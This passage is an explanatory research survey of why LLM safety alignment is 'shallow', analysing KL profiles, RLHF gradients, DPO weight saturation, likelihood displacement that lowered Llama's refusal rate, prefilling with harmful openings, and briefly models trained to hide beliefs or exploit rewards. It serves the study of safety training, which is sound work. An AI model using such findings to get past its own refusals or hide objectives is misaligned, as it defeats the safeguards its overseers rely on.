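If the base model almost never recovers, the best model may still be harmful most of the time, but even the 13% recovery rate in the bottom row is about 130 times the base model's. When developers use a fine-tuned model as the reference, that model's recovery rate replaces the base model's.

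In the two-step example with $\lambda = 5$, the formula gives a model that complies 9.6% of the time and ends safely in 94% of those cases, so about 0.5% of all responses are harmful. The divergence from the base model is 0.38 at the first token. At the second token, it is 1.96 after compliance and zero after refusal, which averages 0.19 over the model's own responses. The average divergence therefore falls from the first token to the second, as Young predicts, but a profile computed on compliant responses, like the one Qi and colleagues measured, would rise.

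Young also gives a formula for the optimum at positions within the harm horizon, but it puts the expected harm $h_t$ in the exponent instead of averaging $e^{-\lambda\,\text{Harm}}$. The two agree when the harm weight $\lambda$ is small. With $\lambda = 5$ and the base model's expected harm of 0.9, Young's formula would cut compliance to 1.1% instead of 9.6%, because it doesn't account for the fact that training can also make the rest of a compliant response safer.

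The optimum may spread its change over many positions. Suppose the 10% chance of a safe ending comes from a 0.1% chance, at each of 105 positions, of switching permanently to a refusal, and a response counts as harmful only if it never switches. With $\lambda = 5$, the divergence along a response that hasn't yet switched is 0.013 at the first of these positions, 0.033 halfway and 0.51 at the last. A real harmful answer may reveal everything important well before its end. A later refusal would then not lower the score, so the divergence would be zero from that point on.

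So the optimum is shallow only to the extent that harm is already settled, and no one seems to have measured how quickly that happens. In Qi and colleagues' prefilling tests, 42.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's outputs were harmful after 5 fixed tokens and 57.0% after 40, but these rates are averages over prompts. If every prompt had these odds, the variance of the outcome would be about 0.24 in both cases, close to the maximum of 0.25, and harm would be almost completely undecided even after 40 tokens. If the model instead always continued harmfully on some prompts and never on others, the outcome was already settled for each prompt. Distinguishing these cases would require sampling many continuations of the same opening.

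A transformer should in principle be able to approximate the optimum closely. Blondel and colleagues show that every distribution over complete responses corresponds to exactly one set of next-token distributions, even though the right next token may depend on everything that could follow. If every logit is within $\epsilon$ of its optimal value, the divergence from the optimum over a response of at most $T$ tokens is at most $2T\epsilon$. They also show that a transformer can reach any desired accuracy, although its internal width has to grow with the vocabulary. Their experiments used tiny synthetic language models, for which they could compute the optimum exactly. Developers can't do this for a real vocabulary, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, so they have to approach the optimum through training.

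### Rarely visited contexts

A model that behaves like its base model where harm is still undecided has therefore not reached the optimum, and training is the most likely reason. The optimum specifies what to do in every context, however rare. But in RLHF, as the data-coverage hypothesis holds, a context affects the update only as often as the model being trained reaches it, and the KL penalty in that context is limited in the same way. If the model in the two-step example complied once in 1,000 responses and then recovered 1% of the time, the gradient at the second token would be about 0.00001, compared with 0.045 at the start.

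Reinforcement learning theorists knew about this difficulty before anyone applied it to safety training. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) constructs a case in which training always starts from a single state, so the gradient almost vanishes while the policy, the rule for choosing actions, is still far from optimal. *PC-PG* (2020) notes that, in general, gradient methods can find the global optimum when training covers the possible states widely, but often stall when it doesn't.

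Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a related result for language models. Let $V(x)$ be the expected reward on a prompt $x$, and $\text{STD}(x)$ the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own responses. Then

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le 6L\gamma\,\text{STD}(x)^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the maximum response length and $\gamma$ limits how sensitive the logits are to the parameters. If all of a model's responses to a prompt earn nearly the same reward, the prompt teaches almost nothing, even if that reward is terrible. A model that always answers a dangerous question gets as little gradient from it as one that always refuses.

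When the reward is minus the harm score, the square of this standard deviation equals the sum of harm information over all positions. Razin and colleagues' theorem therefore limits the total signal on a prompt, and Young's theorem shows how that signal is distributed within the response. In the two-step example, the standard deviation falls from 0.50 to 0.09 as the probability of refusal rises to 0.99. Razin and colleagues' limit shrinks only threefold, while the actual gradients shrink by factors of 25 and 50.

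The effect is common on ordinary tasks. Razin and colleagues used reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-2 and T5-base, two small language models, on seven text-generation datasets. On three of the datasets, many prompts had a low reward and almost no variation in reward before training. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward and how much that reward changed was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning. On IMDB, where few prompts had this problem, the correlation was 0.72 for both methods.

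To rule out the possibility that models fail on such prompts because random sampling never finds a good response, Razin and colleagues built small classification tasks in which they could compute the expected gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on inputs whose reward initially varied little, while supervised fine-tuning reached one quickly. In a simplified linear model, they proved that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as $1/\text{STD}^2$, compared with $\ln(1/\text{STD})$ for supervised fine-tuning. For a standard deviation of 0.01, these expressions equal 10,000 and about 4.6, up to constant factors.

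A higher learning rate didn't help, since it enlarges the updates from all prompts alike, and neither did more random sampling. A round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand did help, raising the average training reward after reinforcement learning on NarrativeQA from 0.10 to 0.54. With 1% of the labeled inputs and 40% of the fine-tuning steps, the model still reached 96% of the reward it got with the full round. None of these experiments concerned safety or used rewards learned from human feedback.

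In safety training, fine-tuning on refusals first may make it harder for reinforcement learning to train later positions in a response. Refusal openings become nearly certain before reinforcement learning begins, so the model gets almost no practice recovering from harmful ones. A more accurate reward model wouldn't solve this. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model if it gives nearly equal rewards to the responses that the initial model produces.

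The rarity of harmful behavior can also protect a model from learning more of it. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports on models trained with reinforcement learning in an environment that could reinforce harmful exploitation. The base versions of Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B developed a lot of it, while some safety-trained chat models of the same size showed little or none. According to the paper, safety training makes harmful behavior so rare that the reward has little to reinforce.

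### Limits of Young's analysis

Young reports no experiments. The analysis considers one prompt at a time and gives no rule for combining results across prompts. It also assumes the harm score is known, but in practice a reward model estimates it. If that estimate depended mainly on the opening of a response, the reward model would have a short harm horizon, and training would give no signal at later positions even where the real harm still depended on them.

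The main KL formula assumes that each position has its own parameters, and an appendix drops this assumption. With shared parameters, updates driven by the first tokens also shift predictions at late positions, so the divergence can be above zero even past the harm horizon. Young proves that these side effects are uncorrelated with expected harm where harm is already settled. This holds because expected harm is constant there, and a constant is uncorrelated with everything. The proof doesn't cover harmful contexts from which the model might recover, so the side effects could still matter in those.

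The appendix yields a testable prediction. At late positions, an aligned model should differ from its base model but be no more likely to switch to a refusal after harmful text. Bach and colleagues measured a late divergence of about 0.5, which fits the first half of the prediction. Testing the second half would require giving both models the same harmful openings and comparing how often each switches to a refusal.

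The gradient formula also assumes that the current model writes the training responses, so it doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning. Young presents the results as covering DPO, but standard DPO learns from stored pairs of responses. Although DPO and reward training share an optimum, the stored data determines how often DPO trains on a response, regardless of how often the current model would produce it.

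### Rewards for individual tokens

If a single score at the end gives too little signal at later positions, developers could reward tokens or steps individually, but this changes the optimum only if it changes the sum of the rewards. As Blondel and colleagues note, any score for a complete response can be written as a sum of per-token rewards, for instance with zeros everywhere except at the last token. Developers could give each token a reward of $-\Delta_t$, penalizing it for the harm it adds, and the average gradient would still be the same. The individual updates would be less noisy, because they would no longer depend on chance events later in the response.

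Rewards can also change a response's total reward without changing the best policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates a 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues about step rewards equal to the change in a potential $\Phi$, which assigns a number to each state (here, each context). Over a response of finite length, these rewards add up to the final potential minus the initial one. If every complete response ends at the same potential, the total reward changes by the same amount for all responses to a prompt.

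The result carries over to training with a KL penalty. *From r to Q* (2024) shows that a language model's logits can be read as soft Q-values, which combine a token's immediate reward with the value of what may follow. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), adding a potential-based reward shifts all soft Q-values in a context by the same amount. Softmax is unaffected by such a shift, so the optimal next-token probabilities stay the same.

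Other step rewards do change the objective, sometimes in unwanted ways. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus repeated at every step can favor longer sequences. If each harmless token earned a reward of 0.01, a 300-token refusal would earn 3 and a 20-token refusal only 0.2, so the model would learn to write longer refusals.

Process rewards, which score the steps toward an answer, can target safety more directly. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a judge model finds the first sentence of the reasoning that shows awareness of harm. The reward is higher the earlier this sentence comes, and zero if there is none. The model therefore gets more reward for noticing harm late than for never noticing it, which encourages recovery partway through. Because the reward is highest when the model notices harm early, it probably also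 pushes the decision toward the start.

None of these rewards changes how often the model reaches a context. If the model refuses with probability 0.99 in the two-step example, making the reward at the second token ten times larger would raise the gradient there from 0.0009 to 0.009. Keeping the original reward but starting every training response after compliance would raise the gradient to 0.09. Young's proposed recovery penalty uses this second approach, scoring the model on harmful openings drawn from a separate distribution.

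## How DPO spreads one preference signal over all tokens

In reward training, a model that reliably refuses rarely reaches a harmful context. DPO trains on stored pairs of responses, and the rejected one can be a complete harmful answer, so training also covers late positions in harmful text. But the model learns less at those positions the better it already separates the two whole responses, and a few tokens can be enough to separate them.

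### One weight for the whole pair

Call the bracket in the DPO loss the margin, $m = \beta\rho(y_w) - \beta\rho(y_l)$. The loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference probabilities are constants, so only the log-probabilities of the current model contribute to the gradient. Each of these is a sum over positions, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x, y_{l,<t})\Big]$$

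The same weight $\sigma(-m)$ multiplies the gradient of every token in both responses. Training pushes up the probabilities of tokens in the preferred response and pushes down those in the rejected one. The weight starts at 0.5, approaches 1 if the model ranks the pair wrongly, and approaches 0 as the model learns to rank it correctly. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the language model could degenerate.

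Tokens still differ in their own gradients. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti et al., 2026) points out that the absolute entries of a token's logit gradient add up to $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. As training succeeds, this sum shrinks for preferred tokens, as in SFT, but grows for rejected ones, from 0.02 at a probability of 0.99 to 1.98 at a probability of 0.01. A rejected token's own gradient therefore pushes it down harder as the model learns to avoid it, and only the shared weight slows this.

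### How the weight saturates

The table shows the weight for $\beta = 0.1$, where the difference in log-ratios is $\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)$.

| Difference in log-ratios | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.018 |
| 80 | 8 | 0.0003 |

Suppose the first five tokens of the two responses produce the entire difference of 40. The probabilities at position 100 may have barely moved, but the weight on the gradients there has fallen from 0.5 to 0.018, a 28-fold reduction. The model has almost stopped learning from the late tokens because the early ones have already separated the pair.

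Most of that difference would have to come from the rejected response. A preferred token with a reference probability of 0.05 can gain at most $\ln 20$, or about 3, in log probability, so five of them can contribute at most 15. To make up the other 25, each of the five rejected tokens would have to become about 150 times less likely.

Late tokens can saturate the weight too. If training made every token of a 400-token rejected response about 10% less likely, each log-probability would fall by roughly 0.1, and the total difference would again be 40. The opening tokens would have changed very little, but their weight would also be 0.018. Saturation can preserve an early concentration that has another cause, but it doesn't itself favor early positions. Researchers would have to record how much each position contributes to the margin during safety training to find out which case applies.

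Learning also slows as the margin grows, but it doesn't stop. If the gradients inside the bracket kept a constant length, raising the margin from 3 to 4 would take 13 times as long as raising it from 0 to 1. Each pair has its own weight, so pairs the model still ranks poorly continue to change the shared parameters. A curriculum, which presents the pairs in order of difficulty, would still give all tokens of a pair the same weight.

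### Training on harmful contexts

DPO lowers the probability of the harmful token at position 50 of a rejected response, given the 49 harmful tokens before it. SFT on refusals never trains the model on such a context.

Making one harmful token less likely is different from teaching the model to refuse. Ren and Sutherland (2024) show in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that when training lowers a token's probability, softmax moves most of the lost probability to whichever other token was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect. In a harmful context, that other token may well continue the harmful answer in a different way.

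The table gives an example with three possible next words. Each step changes the logits directly with a learning rate of 1 and leaves out $\beta$ and the shared weight.

| Next word | Before training | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful word in the rejected response | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Another harmful wording | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Start of a refusal | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

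Training has reduced the loss by making the stored word at this position much less likely, but it has also made the model slightly less likely to turn to a refusal. With real data the outcome could be better, because other pairs may penalize the second wording, and some of what the model learns from refusal openings may carry over through shared parameters. At the first position of a model that already tends to refuse, the squeezing effect would help, because the most likely alternative to a harmful opening is a refusal.

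This makes it hard to treat SFT, RLHF and DPO as a single case, as Bach and colleagues do. The signal at late tokens may be weak in SFT because the token is already well predicted, in RLHF because the context is rare or the outcome is settled, and in DPO because the model has already separated the preferred and rejected responses. None of these causes is position itself, and each needs a different measurement.

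Part of the common claim still holds, because all three methods share the softmax gradient and, with ordinary data, give the model little practice at switching from a harmful opening to a refusal. Proving that gradients at late tokens are small in all three would take more than these shared features. Even the bound that Lyu and colleagues extend to DPO assumes that the model's predictions at late tokens are nearly certain, in both harmful answers and refusals.

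### Where preferred and rejected responses differ

If the opening of a response already shows which one in a pair is better, training would concentrate there under almost any loss. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the opening is enough by cutting both responses in every pair to the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of their tokens. They trained reward models from Gemma-2B-it on the shortened pairs and measured their accuracy on RewardBench, a set of comparisons between responses. They also used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on shortened pairs from the Skywork dataset. The table gives the DPO models' length-corrected win rates against a baseline on AlpacaEval 2.

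| Training | Full | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| Reward model, UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| Reward model, RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| Reward model, SHP (written by people) | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |
| DPO, Skywork | 24.9 | 25.2 | 24.9 | 23.5 | 21.1 |

Training on the first half of each response worked about as well as training on the whole response. The improvement on RLHFlow deserves less attention, since it came almost entirely from the reasoning category, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7%. In a separate test on UltraFeedback, average accuracy fell from 88% with full responses to 70.5% with only the first tenth. Guessing would give 50%, so the first tenth preserved a little over half of the improvement over guessing.

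These results do not show that the first few tokens are enough. The Llama model scored 21.5 before DPO, so training on the first quarter of each response did not improve it. A quarter of a 300-token response is 75 tokens, far more than the few positions where Qi, Panda and colleagues found most of the effect of safety training. The signal may come earlier for safety. On the safety part of RewardBench, the Skywork reward model lost only about 2 points when trained on the first quarter, compared with 21 on ordinary chat. But the UltraFeedback and RLHFlow models both lost more than 6 points on safety.

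Qi, Qiu and colleagues also computed a KL profile for a Llama-3 model trained with DPO, using its SFT version as the reference. On 1,000 general instructions, the divergence was high on the first tokens and then fell. Because the reference is the SFT model, the decline comes from the preference training alone, and it appears on prompts mostly unrelated to safety.

### The reward-generation gap

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, also found that quality differences appear early. They cut 1,000 pairs of UltraFeedback responses at various points, had language models complete them, and scored the results with a reward model. Completions of the preferred responses began to score higher at early cutoffs, and the gap widened more and more slowly as the openings got longer.

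Xiao and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion from Bach and colleagues. They argue that early tokens have too little influence on training, not too much. Early mistakes affect the rest of a response, but DPO weights every token's log-ratio equally, so the many later tokens of a long response can outweigh the few early ones. They call this mismatch between training and generation a reward-generation gap.

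Their remedy, POET, cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one. They tested it by training models with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, with the safer response as the preferred one, and having Llama Guard 3 judge the answers to 500 harmful instructions. POET raised the share of safe answers from 45.2% to 82.1% for Mistral-7B and from 78.3% to 87.3% for Llama-3-8B. Removing some late tokens could hardly have made such a difference if late tokens contributed almost nothing to training.

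The improvement may come more from equal lengths than from the emphasis on openings. The table compares several ways of training Mistral-7B with DPO on general preferences.

| Tokens used in training | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Both complete responses | 12.9 |
| First half of each response | 17.2 |
| All tokens, with weights that decline with position | 15.1 |
| A random subset, chosen to reduce length bias | 22.4 |
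| Both responses cut to the shorter length | 24.7 |
| Both cut to the shorter length, then to half of that | 24.9 |

Most of the improvement came from using a random subset of tokens, with no preference for early ones. Giving early tokens more weight helped only a little. This fits the saturation example with the 400-token rejected response, where small changes to many tokens add up to a margin large enough to saturate the loss, while the opening barely changes.

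POET also depends on the preferred response still being better after the cut. In one dataset where this held for 93.8% of pairs, POET lowered the win rate by 2.8 points. Xiao and colleagues warn that it may not suit tasks such as mathematics, where the decisive difference can come at the end.

### Does the data or the loss cause the concentration?

Most of the evidence suggests that the preference signal is concentrated early in responses because of the data. The reward models in the truncation experiment score each response as a whole, with no separate loss terms for individual tokens, yet they too learned most of what they needed from the first half. The same happened with the human-written SHP responses, so the pattern isn't just caused by models writing from left to right.

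The DPO gradient leads to the same conclusion. Suppose two responses are identical up to position 79 and differ at position 80. At each of the first 79 positions, both have the same token in the same context, so the gradients of their log-probabilities are equal. DPO gives these gradients the same weight and opposite signs, so they cancel exactly. DPO therefore gets no direct signal from those positions, however early they are. The first signal comes at position 80, although the resulting updates to shared parameters can change predictions at other positions.

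In safety pairs, a refusal and a harmful answer usually differ from the first word. The opening therefore receives a strong signal, and saturation may leave the later tokens less trained. Researchers could test this by giving both responses the same neutral introduction, varying its length, and checking whether the largest change in the KL profile moves with the point where the responses start to differ.

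### Gradient entanglement

DPO can also change the wrong probabilities, since the margin can grow while both responses become less likely or both become more likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trace this to what they call gradient entanglement. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. After one small step, the changes are approximately

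$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is the learning rate times $\beta$ times the shared weight. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is large when both gradients would change the parameters in similar ways. If $g_w$ has length 3, $g_l$ has length 5 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the inner product is 12. The preferred log-probability then changes by $-3C$ and the rejected one by $-13C$. The margin has grown, but the preferred response has become less likely.

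The two log-probabilities move in the intended directions only if the inner product is smaller than both squared lengths. On TL;DR, a summarization dataset, the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses tended to rise and fall together. Both rose overall for Mistral-7B and fell for Llama-3-8B. A rise in both would be a serious problem in safety training if the rejected response were harmful.

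Yuan and colleagues use a simplified model to derive DPO's effect at each position when two responses differ in a single token. Nothing changes before the differing token, the preferred token becomes more likely at that position, and the preferred response's later tokens become less likely. These later tokens are the same in both responses, but their contexts differ slightly. Training raises their probability in one context and lowers it in the other, and the two effects no longer cancel exactly.

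They tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short texts. When the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred response became more likely. When both responses continued with the same words after the label, the preferred response became less likely, and its likelihood fell further when the shared ending was longer. The explanation is incomplete, because the approximate condition still predicted an increase for these longer responses.

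The shared ending resembles shallow alignment because the useful change occurs where the responses first differ. But the late tokens get enough signal, and training changes them in the wrong direction, so a longer run could make them worse.

### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the preferred response's probability during successful DPO training "likelihood displacement". They produced it with one prompt and one-token responses, so there were no later positions for a signal to fade toward. In OLMo-1B, training to prefer "No" over "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 and raised the probability of "Yes", among other words.

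This happens because each token's logit is the inner product of the hidden state and that token's unembedding vector. To increase the margin, training moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. For example, suppose the vectors have a single dimension, agreement, with "Yes" at 2, "No" at −2 and "Never" at −3. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is +1, so the hidden state moves toward agreement. For each unit it moves, the logit of "No" falls by 2 and that of "Never" falls by 3, which improves the margin, but the logit of "Yes" rises by 2.

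This result only appears to conflict with the single-word case in Yuan and colleagues, where the preferred word always gains probability. Their proof keeps the hidden states fixed and trains only the final layer, whereas displacement occurs here because the hidden state moves.

For longer responses, Razin, Malladi and colleagues use a similarity measure called the CHES score. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden states across the positions of the preferred and rejected responses. The score is

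$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score should mean more displacement. When models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, ranking the groups by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. The edit distance between the two responses in a pair did not predict displacement.

The effect can partly undo safety training. In one experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two responses to each unsafe prompt in a dataset and was then trained with DPO to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so on those pairs the model learned to prefer one refusal over another. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized scores prevented the drop, as did training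 on more varied responses written by other models and labeled by humans.

Incomplete learning can't explain why training more than halved Llama's refusal rate while the DPO loss went down. If the signal had only been too weak for the model to learn fully, training should have left the refusal rate unchanged or raised it slightly.

### Measurements of the squeezing effect

In displacement, the tokens that gain probability are those that lie in the direction of the parameter change. In squeezing, probability moves to whatever was already most likely under the model, and the effect is strongest when the rejected response was unlikely to begin with. Lowering the probability of an unlikely response can also lower the probability of nearly all other responses.

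Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, the log-probabilities of the preferred response, the rejected response and various rephrasings all fell. To find where the probability had gone, they gave the model the preferred response and recorded the most likely next token at each position. The average log-probability of this sequence rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, even though no one had trained the model on it.

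They then included the rejected responses in the SFT stage, which made those responses more likely before DPO. The other responses lost probability more slowly, as the theory predicts. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the standard model 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. Stored responses from other models are often unlikely under the model in training, so squeezing is a greater risk with them than with responses the model has just written. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this to explain why DPO often works better on a model's own responses.

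The squeezing effect can occur at any position where training pushes down an unlikely token. It could make a KL profile decline if early rejected tokens were the least likely, but it could equally cause large changes late in a response.

### Explanations and remedies since 2024

Later work has refined these accounts without settling on one cause. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several papers identify pairs with similar responses as the cause but measure similarity differently. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to the updates from rejected responses, which make prediction errors grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply. According to *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), much of the displacement comes from a few outlier tokens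 whose probabilities drop sharply. This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that displacement varies smoothly with token position.

The KL penalty may also contribute. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) considers penalties $f(r)$ on the ratio $r$ between a response's new and reference probabilities. Such a penalty can prevent displacement only if $f$ does not have its minimum below $r = 1$. The usual function for the KL penalty, $r\ln r$, fails this condition because its minimum is at about $r = 0.37$. The paper does not prove that the condition is sufficient.

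Removing the negative signal could make DPO generalize worse. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the two halves of the DPO gradient and finds that the rejected half may help DPO generalize better than SFT. Dutulescu and colleagues therefore keep the rejected half but reduce the penalty on rejected tokens whose gradients resemble those of preferred responses. With a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, this change raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 41.0 to 42.0 at $\beta = 0.1$. Random weights with the same average did worse, so the smaller penalty alone doesn't explain the gain.

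Lowering $\beta$ had a much larger effect. At $\beta = 0.002$, the log-ratio difference has to reach 2,000 before the shared weight falls to 0.018, so saturation hardly limits training. Standard DPO lost almost all of its benchmark performance at this setting, while the version with token weights scored 47.8. Delaying saturation lets training on late tokens continue longer, but when all rejected tokens have equal weight, it also lets DPO do more damage to useful behavior. None of the 11 benchmarks measured refusals.

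## Whether base-favored tokens reveal unfinished learning

Developers seldom publish gradients from safety training, so outsiders can't check most released models for a weak signal at late positions. Bach and colleagues propose looking for incomplete learning in the finished model. Their indicator is the base-favored token, a token that the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does in the same context. They interpret these tokens as base-model preferences that safety training only partly removed. But a token counts as base-favored whenever training has lowered its probability, and the definition sets no target for how low it should be.

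### Definition, algorithm and counts

At position $t$, the set of base-favored tokens is

$$\mathcal{B}_t = \{v : \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) > \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\}$$

The detection algorithm subtracts the aligned model's logits from the base model's and returns the $k$ tokens with the largest differences. Bach and colleagues set $k$ to 100 in their training experiments. The algorithm always returns $k$ tokens, however similar the two models are. It ranks tokens by the ratio of their probability under the base model to their probability under the aligned model, not by how much probability they lost. Ignoring a constant that is the same for all tokens, a token that falls from one in a billion to one in a trillion has a difference of 6.9, while a token that falls from 0.50 to 0.01 has a difference of 3.9.

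Bach and colleagues counted base-favored tokens using HEx-PHI prompts with harmful openings and, for comparison, ordinary instructions from the Databricks Dolly dataset. The table gives approximate counts, with positions numbered from 0.

| Positions | Harmful contexts | Benign contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 45 | 30 |
| 15 onward | 35 | 25 |

These numbers can't come from an algorithm that always returns 100 tokens. They are also too low to fit the literal definition. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and two different networks almost never give a token exactly the same probability, so the full set would probably contain thousands of tokens. The counts presumably cover only a shortlist, such as the most likely tokens.

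The counts compare a Llama-3.1 base model with a Llama-3 aligned model, so some base-favored tokens may come from differences between the releases rather than from alignment. If those differences add about as many tokens in harmful contexts as in benign ones, the gap between the two contexts is more reliable than the counts themselves. But only the harmful contexts had a forced opening, so the gap may not be due to harmfulness alone. A better control would add forced openings to the benign prompts too.

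### Mostly punctuation and formatting

Bach and colleagues also list the 15 most frequent base-favored tokens. The top three are a special end marker (117 occurrences), an opening square bracket (72) and a line break (71). The list also includes quotation marks, slashes, ellipses, "https" and a few ordinary words such as "Why" and "Make". None of the tokens is explicitly harmful. Bach and colleagues conclude that safety training began to change the model's general linguistic habits but did not complete the change.

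A simpler explanation is that base models learn from web pages, which are full of links and brackets, while an assistant's answers need fewer of them. Training a model to answer in a chat format would make these tokens less probable even if the training data contained nothing about safety. Since nobody has specified how often a safe model should write "https", there is no way to tell whether training has lowered its probability enough.

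The tokens that alignment promotes are also largely stylistic. Lin and colleagues compared three pairs of models and found that the most frequent of these tokens were similar in all three, although two of the aligned models had gone through only supervised fine-tuning. Changes in style and formatting are therefore a common result of instruction training.

Auditors use almost the same calculation to find out what training did to a model. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) take the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position and count how often each token appears across many texts. They tested this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had given 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and then trained to hide those beliefs. The most frequent tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", which matched two of the beliefs, and the full list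 pointed to at least a third of the 52.

An earlier abstract of *Diff Mining* describes the tokens as "amplified or suppressed" by fine-tuning. Base-favored tokens are the suppressed ones, so they should also be traces of what training did. Some of these traces are accidental. In a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments, Kocher and colleagues found a group of tokens that were almost all words in capitals, which came from the headings of the training documents. Punctuation among base-favored tokens may be a similar trace of formatting.

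### A vocabulary of four tokens

To see what the count measures, suppose the first of four tokens starts a refusal, and the base model gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Training changes these to 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The second and third tokens are now base-favored because their probabilities fell. The fourth is not, because its probability stayed the same.

Suppose the goal of training is to make the refusal certain. The table uses KL divergence to compare several models with the base model and with this target.

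| Model | Probabilities | Base-favored tokens | Divergence from the base model | Divergence of the target from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Partly trained | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Fully trained | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Trained in the wrong direction | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 | 1 | 0.42 | 2.30 |

Finishing the training raises the count from two to three. The untrained model has the lowest count, and the model that became worse at refusing has a lower count than the model that learned perfectly. The models are in the right order only in the last column, which uses the target.

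This follows from the definition. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so the differences between them sum to zero:

$$\sum_v \big[\pi_{\text{base}}(v) - \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v)\big] = 0$$

If one token gains probability, at least one other must lose some. Any difference between the models' token probabilities, whatever its cause, therefore produces at least one base-favored token. If training raised only the refusal token's logit, softmax would shrink every other token's probability by the same factor, making all of them base-favored.

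The definition also leaves out the failures that matter most for safety. If training should have raised a refusal word's probability from 0.001 to 0.9 but raised it only to 0.002, the word isn't base-favored, because its probability still went up. A harmful word that training should have suppressed but left unchanged isn't base-favored either.

### Why the count falls with position

According to Bach and colleagues, learning is less complete at later positions. If base-favored tokens indicated incomplete learning, later positions should have more of them, but the count falls from 45 to 35 in harmful contexts and from 30 to 25 in benign ones.

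Bach and colleagues attribute the many early base-favored tokens to "contention" between the base model's preferences and the aligned model's, and the remaining late ones to a weak gradient. Together, these two explanations would fit almost any result. A rising count would show that late learning was incomplete, and they take the falling count as confirmation of shallow alignment because the KL divergence falls too.

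The agreement between the count of base-favored tokens and KL divergence makes sense if both measure how much training changed the model. But then the higher counts in harmful contexts suggest that training changed the model more there, as one would expect of safety training. Bach and colleagues conclude the opposite, that alignment is less complete in harmful contexts. The count is also a crude measure of change, since it falls by only 22% in harmful contexts, while the divergence they report for HEx-PHI prompts falls by about 70%.

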